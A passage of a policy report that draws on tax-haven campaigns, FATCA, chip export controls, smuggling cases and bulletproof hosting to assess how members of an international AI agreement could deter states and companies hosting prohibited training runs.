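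In *OECD Harmful Tax Practices Initiative*, O'Neill (2001) told a Senate subcommittee that no group of countries should interfere in how another country designs its taxes. He also thought it unfair that havens could face penalties from July 2001 while OECD members with similar rules had until April 2003. He still wanted havens to hand over information about Americans suspected of tax evasion.

The OECD gave way on most of this. According to *OECD report on tax havens released* (2001), from New Zealand's Inland Revenue, the OECD agreed that November not to penalise havens any earlier than its own members. It also stopped treating a haven as uncooperative merely because it hosted companies with no real business, and extended the deadline to February 2002.

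The campaign continued after the American reversal. The number of havens that had promised to cooperate rose from 11 in November 2001 to 31 in April 2002, when Makhlouf (2002) announced the second list in *The OECD List of Unco-operative Tax Havens*. But the OECD was now asking for less, and promises were easy to make. Most havens still declined to sign information-sharing treaties until 2008. The OECD removed the last three havens, Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco, from its list in May 2009 after they too promised to cooperate.

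O'Neill also mentioned that some havens refused to share information unless competing havens did the same. An AI host would similarly fear losing its data centres to a neighbour. Treaty members could negotiate with several likely hosts at once and let each host's promise take effect only when the others have made theirs.

### The G20 threat of 2009

The financial crisis of 2008 left rich governments short of money and less patient with tax evasion. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and emerging economies, declared that "the era of banking secrecy is over" and said they were ready to use sanctions against uncooperative havens.

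Each haven had to sign at least 12 treaties under which it would give foreign tax authorities information about account holders on request. The OECD blacklisted Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay, which had not agreed to the standard. All four agreed within a week and the OECD emptied the list, according to The Financial Express' *OECD removes all countries from blacklist of tax havens* (2009). By the end of the year the world's havens had signed more than 300 treaties.

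*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman 2014) used confidential quarterly figures on how much the residents of each country held in banks in 13 havens to compare pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that did not. After a treaty between France and Switzerland, for example, the French would hold about 11 percent less in Swiss banks than they would have without it. Some of these deposits belong to companies with no reason to fear the treaties. If tax evaders own half, their deposits fell by about 22 percent.

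Depositors brought little of this money home. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but money moved from havens that had signed many treaties to those that had signed few. Deposits fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard, and rose by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed two. On average, each treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2 percent in every haven that had no treaty with it.

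The evidence that the treaties reduced deposits in the havens that signed is stronger than the evidence that they moved deposits to other havens. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not react to the treaties, so a general decline in the signing havens probably does not explain the fall. But when Johannesen and Zucman controlled for everything that changed from year to year in each country and each haven, they could no longer detect the movement between havens.

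An evader might react to a treaty by moving to a state that it doesn't cover. Soon after the French-Swiss treaty, someone secretly recorded one of France's richest people discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with a wealth manager. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such treaty with France. The money returned to France only after newspapers published the recordings.

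The treaties required too little of the havens. A tax authority had to name a suspect and explain its suspicion before it could get any information. The United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. The target of 12 treaties was also easy to meet because havens could sign them with each other, as they did for almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009.

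An AI agreement would repeat this mistake if it required each host to sign a fixed number of inspection agreements. The host could sign them with friendly states that have no AI developers rather than with the states that evaders come from. If members pressed hosts one at a time, training runs would move to another host, as the deposits seem to have done.

### Making banks report

The US Congress took a different approach in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report on their American customers every year. If a bank refuses, anyone in the United States who owes it certain payments, such as interest and dividends, must hold back 30 percent. A bank that receives $100 million a year in such payments would lose $30 million a year by refusing, perhaps to protect a few hundred American customers.

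The penalty falls on the bank, so a haven's government cannot shield its banks by refusing to negotiate. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all financial institutions agreed to report, and the first reports arrived in 2015. Few other countries could have imposed this penalty alone, because few have financial markets that every large bank needs.

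The G20 endorsed automatic reporting for all countries in September 2013. Under the resulting Common Reporting Standard, banks tell their own government about foreign customers' accounts, and that government passes the data to the customers' home countries. More than 100 countries and territories, including all the large offshore centres, began exchanging data in 2017 and 2018.

Boas and colleagues studied the effect of automatic exchange in Denmark, which receives about 650,000 account reports a year. They matched the reports to Danes' tax records and bank transfers, and ran an experiment with random audits. They estimate that it reduced the offshore tax gap, the tax Danes owe on foreign wealth but do not pay, by about 70 percent. Danes brought home about 40 percent of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden and declared another 20 percent. The tax authority could now use audits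 to find a further 10 percent that was still undeclared.

The researchers tested whether the policy caused people to bring money home by comparing transfers to Denmark from people's own haven accounts with payments from other people's haven accounts, which the policy gave no one a reason to change. Transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150 percent relative to the other payments. The rise began in 2013, years before the first reports, so the announcement alone persuaded some evaders to act. Members of an AI agreement could also benefit from announcing early that cloud companies will have to report from a firm date.

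Reporting still has gaps. The Danish tax authority received no report from the bank in close to 30 percent of the cases where a Dane moved money to or from their own foreign account. A government has little reason to check strictly what its banks tell other countries, because it earns no tax by doing so. Some evaders bought foreign property, which the standard does not cover. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that poorer countries may gain less because they have fewer staff to process the reports. But Boas and colleagues cite later studies from France, South Africa and Colombia that also found large improvements.

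The total held offshore has barely changed relative to the world economy. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at about $13 trillion in 2023, roughly 10 percent of world GDP and about the same share as in the early 2000s. However, offshore wealth is usually legal if the owner declares it, and owners now declare much more. EUobserver's *Global 'billionaires tax' could raise €236bn, report finds* puts untaxed offshore wealth at 9 percent of world GDP until 2015 and between 3 and 4 percent since. Oxfam's estimate for 2026, reported by Common Dreams, is $3.5 trillion, just over 3.2 percent.

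Similarly, members of an AI agreement should not judge its success by how many data centres move back to their countries, because a foreign data centre does not harm the agreement if the operator reports its customers and refuses prohibited runs.

Offshore wealth has also moved. Switzerland managed almost half of it before the financial crisis but only 22 percent in 2023, while the share in Asian centres rose from 19 to 37 percent over two decades. Much of Asia's gain probably reflects its economic growth. The US share rose from 2 to 10 percent, and Faye and colleagues cite research that found deposits moving there from havens that had joined the Common Reporting Standard. The United States demands data from foreign banks under FATCA but gives other countries less information in return. A powerful state that polices AI havens but exempts its own data centres could likewise become a haven.

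Many low-income countries receive no data, because the standard requires a country to send reports before it can get them. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) notes that upper-middle-income countries own a growing share of offshore wealth. An AI agreement could avoid leaving states without data by sending reports about a developer to its home state, even if that state has no data centres to report on.

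### The EU list and the minimum tax

The European Union started its own list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions in December 2017. EU governments apply tax measures to listed states, such as refusing deductions for payments made there. The EU does not assess its own members for the list, which invites the complaint of unfairness that O'Neill made in 2001.

The global minimum tax reduces the incentive to use a haven by setting a minimum rate of 15 percent for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a group earns $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 percent. The group's home country can collect roughly the missing $10 million, so the group gains almost nothing by booking the profit there. The haven then has reason to raise its own rate and collect that money itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 percent for large groups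 from 2025.

In January 2026 the governments behind the tax agreed to exempt groups based in the United States from the rules that let other countries collect the difference. These groups still owe any minimum tax charged by the country where they earn the profit. The United States argued that its own taxes already served the same purpose, and members of Congress had earlier threatened to tax investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. An AI agreement would face the same danger, because a state with a large market can demand an exemption and threaten to retaliate if refused.

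### Why some tools worked better

Tax havens made promises when they were named, but evaders changed their behaviour much more when banks had to report them. This is a reason to penalise the companies an AI haven depends on, or to make using the haven unprofitable.

The later campaigns also demanded more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. The G20's threat in 2009 was effective in one sense, since every haven agreed within days to do what the G20 asked. If the G20 had asked for automatic reports instead of 12 treaties, the threat might have achieved much more. Members of an AI agreement should therefore decide what they want from a host before they choose the penalty, because even a severe penalty achieves little if the host can avoid it by signing something that changes nothing.

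Johannesen and Zucman recommend asking all havens for the same thing at once. For AI, members could go further and attach the penalty to the training run, wherever it takes place. A developer would then gain nothing by moving from a listed state to one not yet listed.

### Market penalties for AI havens

Members have at least four ways to make an AI haven less profitable without restricting its supply of chips. A developer could try to evade each of them.

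Members would **ban companies from selling models trained in a listed state**, or access to such models, on their territory. A developer that had spent $500 million on training would lose many of its best customers. Like the minimum tax, the ban removes the gain from training in a listed state, but only if members can tell where a model was trained. This is difficult because a model's weights contain no reliable record of where the training happened. The developer could do a short final round of training in a member state and call the model local. It could also train a second model on the first one's answers (distillation) and sell only the second.

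To make this harder, members could put the burden of proof on the seller. Anyone selling a highly capable model would have to produce chip records and bills for its training, which inspectors could compare with the cloud company's records. The rule would also catch training runs in states that members had overlooked, because it would not depend on a list. It would be expensive for small developers, which is a reason to apply it only to the most capable models. It would not stop a developer that gives the weights away, or one that never sells its model and instead uses it to trade shares or design drugs.

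**Loss of cloud and payment services.** A developer that trains a model in a haven may still want to serve users elsewhere, which requires data centres near them and a way to take payment. Members could forbid their cloud companies, banks and card networks from dealing with the developer. It could get around this with a shell company, a reseller in a non-member state or cryptocurrency, which is much easier with a few large customers than with millions of ordinary ones.

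Members could also copy FATCA and withhold 30 percent of all payments from their territory to any cloud company that does not report its large training customers. The 100 MW site with newer chips described earlier would earn about $2.4 billion a year in rent. If half of that came from customers in member states, the operator would lose $360 million a year by not reporting, three times what the host government would collect from a 5 percent levy on the rent. The operator would have a strong reason to ask its government to permit reporting.

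This would work best in countries with a large lawful industry, such as Malaysia. It would not affect a site built only for evaders, which has no lawful customers to lose. An operator could also split into two companies, only one of which reports, so members would have to treat companies with the same owner as a single company. The missing reports in Denmark suggest that some operators would break the rule anyway.

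**Exclusion from public contracts.** Members could refuse to buy from any company that has trained a model in a listed state. This is probably the easiest measure to start with, since each government can change its own purchasing terms without waiting for the others to agree. It would affect companies that sell software to armies, hospitals and tax offices, but not those with no public-sector customers. An excluded company could get round the ban by bidding through a reseller or a sister company. Each bidder should therefore have to certify that no company in its corporate group and none of its AI suppliers has trained a model in a listed state, with penalties for fraud if the statement is false.

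Members could make investors liable for a fine on a developer in a haven, since the fine may be impossible to collect from the developer itself, especially if it is a shell company with no assets. Investors would then check where their money goes, much as banks check customers to avoid fines. Like a rule against insuring unregistered sites, this would affect large sites that need outside money but not small ones, such as a thousand chips in an existing building.

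Investors could avoid liability by lending money instead of buying shares, by investing through a fund in a non-member state, or by signing the deal before members list the host. The rule would need to cover lenders and any money that investors add to old deals after the listing. It should spare passive investors with tiny stakes, such as a pension fund, because they have no practical way to find out what a data centre is computing.

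The levy on cloud companies that do not report and the proof of origin for models look the most useful of the four, because they don't require a list of havens and they affect companies that want to keep lawful business. Exclusion from public contracts is easy to add. Members would probably need several of these measures together, since a developer that avoids one may still lose money because of another.

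### How large a penalty has to be

A host with an annual GDP of $10 billion has a quarterly GDP of about $2.5 billion. One study found that a FATF listing reduced inflows of foreign capital by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. If an AI listing had the same effect, the host would receive $33 million to $65 million less foreign capital in a quarter. The study's estimate for a whole year implies a loss of $65 million to $110 million.

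The missing capital is similar in size to the revenue from the 5 percent levy on a 100 MW site, which would be $50 million to $120 million a year depending on the chips. But the levy is income, whereas the country would have had to repay much of the capital or pass the profits to foreign owners. If the capital would have earned 10 percent a year in local businesses and cost 6 percent in interest, the country loses only the 4 percent difference, or $2.6 million to $4.4 million in the first year.

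The cost could be higher. A sudden shortage of foreign money can stop building projects and put people out of work. Lenders may also charge more when borrowers renew existing debts. If the country owed $5 billion abroad and its interest rate rose by one percentage point, it would eventually pay an extra $50 million a year. That would matter more to the finance minister than the missing inflows, but it would only match the levy from the site with older chips.

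To deter a host, the penalty multiplied by the chance that other states find out and act must exceed the host's gain. The table shows the yearly cost that members would have to impose. Its last row uses the upper limit for a host that takes half of the extra rent when evaders pay double.

| Host's yearly gain | Cost needed at a 25% chance | At a 50% chance | At a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (levy, older chips) | $200 million | $100 million | $56 million |
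| $120 million (levy, newer chips) | $480 million | $240 million | $133 million |
| $1.2 billion (half of the extra rent) | $4.8 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.3 billion |

A listing that works only by discouraging foreign capital would not deter the host in most of these cases. In the last row, members would have to destroy between an eighth and almost half of the host's economy, which would be cruel and hard to justify. Members would do better to reduce the host's gain. If the measures on model sales and cloud payments cut the rent by 80 percent, the levy from newer chips would fall from $120 million to $24 million. At a 50 percent chance, the cost needed to deter the host would fall from $240 million to $48 million.

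The government gains only about $85,000 from a single run on a thousand chips. Even if the chance of discovery were one in a hundred, a penalty above $8.5 million would outweigh that gain. But the government may not know about such a run, so fining the company that rented out the chips would achieve more than pressuring the government.

These calculations hold only if the host wants money. A government that wants the trained model for its army or intelligence services may accept a large loss, and it will not care whether anyone can sell the model abroad. Market penalties have little effect on such a host, so members would have to prevent it from obtaining the chips.

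## Withholding chips from a haven

A government that wants a model for its own army can tolerate being publicly listed as a haven and losing trade, but it cannot train a large model without imported chips, and the seller's government can forbid the sale. Withholding chips can therefore work where pressure on the haven's reputation, banks or exporters fails. How well it works depends mainly on the size of the training run that other states want to prevent.

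### Who can block each stage

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that has proposed a treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI, says that only a few companies make AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC manufactures nearly all the processors, in only a couple of plants in Taiwan. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for this memory.

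| Stage | Main firms | Governments that can block it | Effect on a haven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and sale | Nvidia | United States | Stops new orders at once |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | Stops production, but for all buyers |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands, United States | Keeps others from building a rival factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Limits new chips, including a rival's |

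The United States appears in every row because its export rules also cover many chips and machines that foreign companies make with American technology. It is also best placed to single out one haven. TSMC makes chips to order for Nvidia, so Taiwan could more easily stop production for everyone than stop sales to one country. The Dutch and South Korean governments matter more for preventing a second supplier from emerging. An agreement without the United States would therefore lose most of its power to withhold chips.

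*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sets out three controls for an AI agreement. Members would track every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, normally refuse transfers to states outside the agreement, and halt production at any factory they could not monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests starting with memory, processors, packaging, testing and server assembly. It warns that a state could join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw.

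### How many chips a haven needs

The number of chips a run needs is its total operations (FLOP) divided by the number one chip can complete in the time available. A chip rated at 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100, completes about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days at 40 percent of that speed. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 32,000 chips, and a run of 10^24 takes about 320.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
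|---|---|---|
| Chips for a 90-day run | 320 | 32,000 |
| Chips for a one-year run | 80 | 7,900 |
| Price of the chips for 90 days | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Power for the 90-day run | 0.45 MW | 45 MW |

The prices are based on the draft treaty's figure of about $31,000 a chip. The larger run is close to the frontier, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that the biggest training runs had probably passed 10^26.

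An order for 32,000 chips is hard to hide from the seller, and a haven that cannot place one has few other ways to get that many. Withholding chips is therefore a strong measure against the larger run but a weak one against the smaller run, which needs only 320 chips. Those fit in 40 servers, and a developer could buy them second-hand, through several shell companies, or from a data centre that is replacing its equipment.

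Newer chips reduce these numbers. Nvidia's generation after the H100 is about 2.5 times as fast, so the larger run would take about 13,000 of those chips and the smaller one about 130.

Better algorithms reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for the same performance halved every 8.4 months. After two years at that rate, a haven could match today's 32,000-chip run with about 4,400 chips of the same speed. The study's margin of error, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, gives a range of 800 to 10,000 chips.

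*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of annual efficiency gains from threefold to sixtyfold, and warns that limits on compute would become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. But a developer with few chips may benefit less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of progress made large training runs thousands of times more efficient, but may have made runs of 10^16 operations only about 20 times more efficient. This is limited reassurance, because a run of 10^24 operations is a hundred million times larger.

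### The American tiers of January 2025

The United States has already tried to sort all countries by how many AI chips they could buy. In January 2025 its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons describes three tiers in the framework. Close allies had broad access to chips, China and others in the third tier were effectively barred from buying them, and everyone else, including Singapore, Malaysia and India, faced quotas.

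The rule's exceptions included one for 18 allies and partners and another for limited amounts of compute in any country not under an arms embargo, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Approved companies could also build data centres under a single authorisation. Harithas (2025) explains that the rule was meant to keep second-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it put at 10^26 operations. It therefore targeted frontier-scale training runs, the kind that withholding chips works best against.

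In May 2025 the next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No one ever enforced the quotas, so there is no evidence of how states in the second tier would have responded. The protests do show that restricting most of the world at once provokes political opposition. Parties to an AI agreement could avoid some of that opposition by supplying chips to every state that meets the agreement's standard and refusing only those that do not.

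### Terms for the Gulf and the rules in late 2026

The United States then negotiated with countries one at a time. In May 2025 it agreed to cooperate with the UAE on AI. That November it authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to both G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, which the Saudi government backs (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). One site running 35,000 of these chips together could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

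The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the terms that have applied to the UAE since July 2026. Buyers still need a licence for advanced AI chips unless they are on an approved list. Buyers who are not on the list can apply to join, and the US commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia. Hancock reports that the Saudi company Humain announced plans in October to install around 27,000 more chips with Nvidia.

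The latest change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for five more countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

| Buyer or user | Terms in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
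| Eight American technology companies in the UAE | No licence |
| Other buyers in the UAE | Licence |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence, except for American companies if the exporter files reports |
| Data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries | Licence |

An AI agreement could copy the approved list, the deadline for decisions and the expiry dates. Expiry dates are especially useful because the buyer has to show that it still deserves the chips, whereas under an open-ended approval the seller's government has to prove that the buyer doesn't. But the American conditions mainly concern who gets the chips, and an AI agreement would also have to control what the chips are used to train. Copying the exemption for UAE government agencies would leave the same gap as a treaty that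 covers only civilian AI.

BIS also threatens "countries that tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This threat is the closest existing precedent for penalising an AI haven, because it targets governments as well as companies. It is only weeks old, so nobody can yet tell whether it works. The United States alone decides which countries have tolerated evasion, and a listed state could find that harder to accept than a finding by a joint body.

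### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, a company that could not import American chips could usually rent them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export controls do not cover providing computing power through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

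Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will rent more than a set amount of compute to companies from the embargoed countries. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. Operators must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

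The threshold for rentals is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. That many chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations but less than 40 days for one of 10^24. An AI agreement that limited runs to 10^24 operations would need a much lower threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts linked data centres together but not unconnected ones, though splitting a single run between unconnected centres would slow it down.

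The rule is a useful model for dealing with havens because it controls the service as well as the hardware. But it works by threatening the data centre's future supply of chips, so an operator that doesn't intend to buy more has little to lose.

### Resale and smuggling

Export controls apply when chips are sold, but the chips can be moved afterwards. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an indictment that led to the arrest of a Californian server dealer in October 2026. Prosecutors allege that the business sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using paperwork that misstated the final buyer. In an earlier case, they allege that exports continued for nearly three years. Investigators worked from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had left.

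The same paper cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $31,000 each, that is about 32,000 chips, enough for the larger run. This overstates what a haven could do, because smuggled chips cost more and these probably went to many buyers in a huge market. For the larger run, one developer would have to gather and connect the chips in one place with 45 MW of power. The smaller run would need only 320 chips, or 1 percent of that trade.

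Countries on the route have responded to American pressure. Singapore issued an advisory in April 2025 against using the city to evade other countries' controls, and it charged three men with fraud, as WorldECR (2025) reported. That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export AI chips or move them through the country. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* interprets this as a sign that Malaysia preferred tighter rules to a reputation as a weak link. However, the *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* from Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) covers only export, transit and transhipment, so it doesn't apply to chips that stay in Malaysia and serve foreign customers.

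Both countries still became subject to the new licence requirement in November 2026. Perhaps their controls were too weak, but other governments may conclude that reform brings them little benefit.

Governments can also blacklist companies. The United States was preparing to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore chip company tied to an espionage investigation, according to Arab News' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026).

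### Chips that report their location

If chips could report their location, exporters would not have to rely on paperwork. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signed message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 400 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone steals the chip's secret key.

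*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites reports that Nvidia had built location software by December 2025 and that a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Hancock reports that in November lawmakers were trying to include the act and other chip controls in the annual defence bill.

A location report could show that a chip had left Malaysia for a haven, but not what the chip was computing. The owner could also stop the reports by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Members could treat missing reports as a warning, but they would still have to find the chip.

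Members would have more control over chips that need permission to keep working. Ansari describes a proposal to put thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip, with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. Members could refuse to renew the allowance of any chip in a haven. But nobody has a working prototype, and the design would not cover chips already sold. It would also let the supplier's government switch off a lawful customer's chips, so many countries would hesitate to buy them.

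### Chips already in the haven

A ban on sales does not affect chips the host already has. A site with 32,000 of them could complete four runs a year of 10^26 operations each. If the chips lasted four years after the last delivery, the site could complete sixteen such runs in that time.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects outsiders' stocks to matter less as the chips break down and become obsolete. Breakdowns reduce computing capacity, though a haven could slow the loss by buying spare parts or used chips. Obsolescence is a weaker argument under a treaty that limits training. Old chips become obsolete because competitors use better ones for bigger training runs, which members would no longer be doing.

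Members therefore need to set conditions before delivery, especially for countries now buying tens of thousands of chips. They have some time, because few of the chips are in likely havens. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a finding that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, by performance, were in the United States in May 2025.

### Chinese chips and the sellers' interests

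A haven that cannot buy from Nvidia could turn to China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese makers such as Huawei at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and projects that the figure will fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. The paper describes Huawei's best chip as only slightly weaker than Nvidia's H200.

A small share of a large market can supply a haven. If Nvidia made the equivalent of five million H100s in a year, 2.2 percent of that would be 110,000 chips, more than three times what the larger run needs. China's own developers want those chips, so its government would have to choose to give some up. Whether China joined the agreement would matter far more than Huawei's market share.

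Chip sellers could lose large orders under a ban, so they will lobby hard against it. Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, which would be worth almost $19 billion at $31,000 each. Industry helped defeat the tier rule. American policy towards China has also softened. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling certain chips there with case-by-case review. In November the United States approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026).

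If the main supplier keeps changing its rules, a host may wait for the next change. A treaty would bind the supplier more firmly than a regulation it can withdraw in four months, although states can leave treaties too.

### Does denial speed up substitutes or buy years?

Critics argue that a ban on sales gives its targets a reason to build their own supply. Customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will pay for a worse chip, and their money helps its maker improve the next one. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that export controls have had limited long-run success in stopping the spread of technology, and finds little evidence that a performance gap caused by controls lasts long. Ansari also warns that chip production may spread to more countries before monitoring tools are ready.

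Supporters reply that the supply chain is too complex to copy quickly. The forecast that Chinese capacity will shrink relative to Nvidia's supports them for now, even if Chinese output grows. Even a delay can be valuable, because members could use the time to negotiate with the host or develop better monitoring.

Suppose a haven can never gather more than 1,000 chips of H100 speed. To match today's 32,000-chip run in 90 days, it would need algorithms about 32 times as efficient, which means halving the compute required five times. At 8.4 months per halving, the delay would be roughly three and a half years, with a range of about two to six. If the haven let the run last a year, it would need only three halvings, which would take just over two years. At the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress, sixtyfold a year, the 90-day run would be possible after only ten months.

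Both sides may be right, because they have different targets in mind. A small haven cannot build its own chip industry, and refusing to supply it would add little to the demand for Chinese chips. A ban on dozens of countries, or on a large economy, would give a rival maker a market worth investing in. The case for withholding chips is therefore strongest when members withhold them from a few states and keep supplying the rest. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes letting states that join use members' data centres for beneficial work under supervision, which would give them less reason to look for another supplier.

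## Reaching hosts that ignore pressure, from data havens to bulletproof hosting

If a host already has its chips and ignores other penalties, members would have to work through the businesses that keep its data centre running. Police, network companies and governments have tried this against web hosts since 2008, and the results depended heavily on how easily the host could move.

### HavenCo on Sealand

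Sealand is a platform of 120 by 50 feet on two concrete legs, seven miles off the English coast. Britain built it for anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes how a group of American entrepreneurs opened a data centre there in 2000, called HavenCo, to host material that other countries banned.

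The founders had already rejected Anguilla, where gambling and pornography were illegal and a court could close a company. On Sealand they promised armed guards, network links to several countries and server rooms filled with nitrogen, which nobody could enter without breathing gear. They banned spam, hacking and child pornography, but they expected companies to pay for storage that no foreign court could search. They predicted that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

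HavenCo attracted about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Ryan Lackey, a co-founder, admitted in 2003 that it had only covered its day-to-day costs. The nitrogen never existed. Hosting cost about ten times as much as on land. The cable link to England opened late, then went down for two months when its provider went bankrupt in the dot-com crash. The satellite connection that replaced it was about as fast as a good home connection of the time.

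Customers had other reasons to stay away. A court can order a company that does business in its country to produce records kept anywhere, so moving only the data to Sealand gained the customer little. Gambling sites that wanted to take payments in a country had to set up a company there, and most then rented servers there too. Lackey concluded that "Sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc."

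HavenCo also depended on British tolerance. In 1968 a British court acquitted Bates on firearms charges because Sealand stood outside British territorial waters. But Britain extended those waters to twelve miles in 1987 and regards the platform as subject to its law. The founders' fallback plan was to accept British law and run an ordinary data centre.

The Bates family did not want to provoke Britain either. In 2002 it feared that the United States would ask Britain to intervene, so it turned away a customer who wanted to stream films. That November it agreed to take over HavenCo. Lackey says the family broke the agreement within days and shut him out, which Bates's son Michael disputes. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

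The HavenCo case is weak evidence that pressure works, because governments hardly applied any. It is more useful for judging who would use a haven. A developer that wants to sell its model in member states has the same problem as the gambling sites, but one that only wants to use the model itself does not. Both would still have to trust the host. Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much, because it had put itself beyond the reach of any court that might have protected it from Sealand.

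### Hosts that ignore complaints

A bulletproof host rents servers to criminals and promises to ignore complaints and police requests (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). Customers use the servers, for example, to run fraudulent websites or control botnets, which are networks of infected computers that send spam and attack other sites.

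McColo, a company with servers in California and operators in Moscow, hosted the control servers of botnets that sent more than 75 percent of the world's spam. In November 2008, after a *Washington Post* report, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus reported in *Another one bytes the dust* that it saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 percent. Three days later McColo reconnected through a reseller and the botnets began sending spam again, but the network behind that reseller cut the connection within hours.

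Spam started to rise again two weeks after McColo was disconnected and was back at its old level in four months (Martin, 2009, *Spam levels recover*). *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) found that by April 2009 spam had almost fully returned at one research site but was still at about half its peak at a company in Tokyo. The disconnection did lasting damage to Srizbi, a botnet with its control servers at McColo. Srizbi had sent 30 to 45 percent of the Tokyo company's spam, but in early 2009 it sent only 2 to 8 percent because spammers were switching to other botnets.

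German police instead raided CyberBunker, a host in a former NATO bunker on the Mosel, in September 2019, arresting seven people and seizing more than 200 servers. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported that at least two of the men had run an earlier bunker host in the Netherlands. After the Dutch authorities refused that business a licence in 2003, it carried on from Amsterdam for years while telling customers their data was still in the bunker.

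AP's *Germany* (2021) reported that a court convicted eight people of forming a criminal organisation but acquitted them of aiding some 250,000 crimes by their customers. Prosecutors could have similar trouble proving what an AI host knew about each customer. An AI agreement should therefore make it an offence to host a large training run without a licence, whatever the customer intended.

### The sanctions of 2025 and what followed

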